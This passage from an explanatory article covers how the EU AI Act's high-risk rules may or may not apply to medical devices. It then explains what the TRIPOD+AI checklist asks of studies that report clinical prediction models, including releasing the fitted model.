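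Developers still lack detailed instructions. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so it isn't clear how much a hospital would need to know about a set of boosted trees to "interpret" its output.

The duties may never apply directly to most medical devices. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal that would remove devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applied specific ones. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's public health committee largely kept the proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica's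 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Member states would also have to agree before the law changed. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that they insisted on keeping devices under both sets of rules during negotiations over the 2026 amendment.

### Reporting a model under TRIPOD+AI

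TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model, whether they use regression or machine learning. It has no legal force and doesn't require models to be interpretable. Researchers who follow it describe their patients, how they handled missing data, and how they measured performance, including calibration. Reporting how missing oxygen ratios in the Boston database were filled in, for example, would let readers question the rules that depend on those ratios.

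Under the checklist, developers should also provide the full model, as a formula, code or another form that lets outsiders make predictions for new patients, and state any restrictions on access. They can meet this item with a million-parameter forest by releasing the fitted model, but may not meet it by printing a list of rules with rounded cut-offs.
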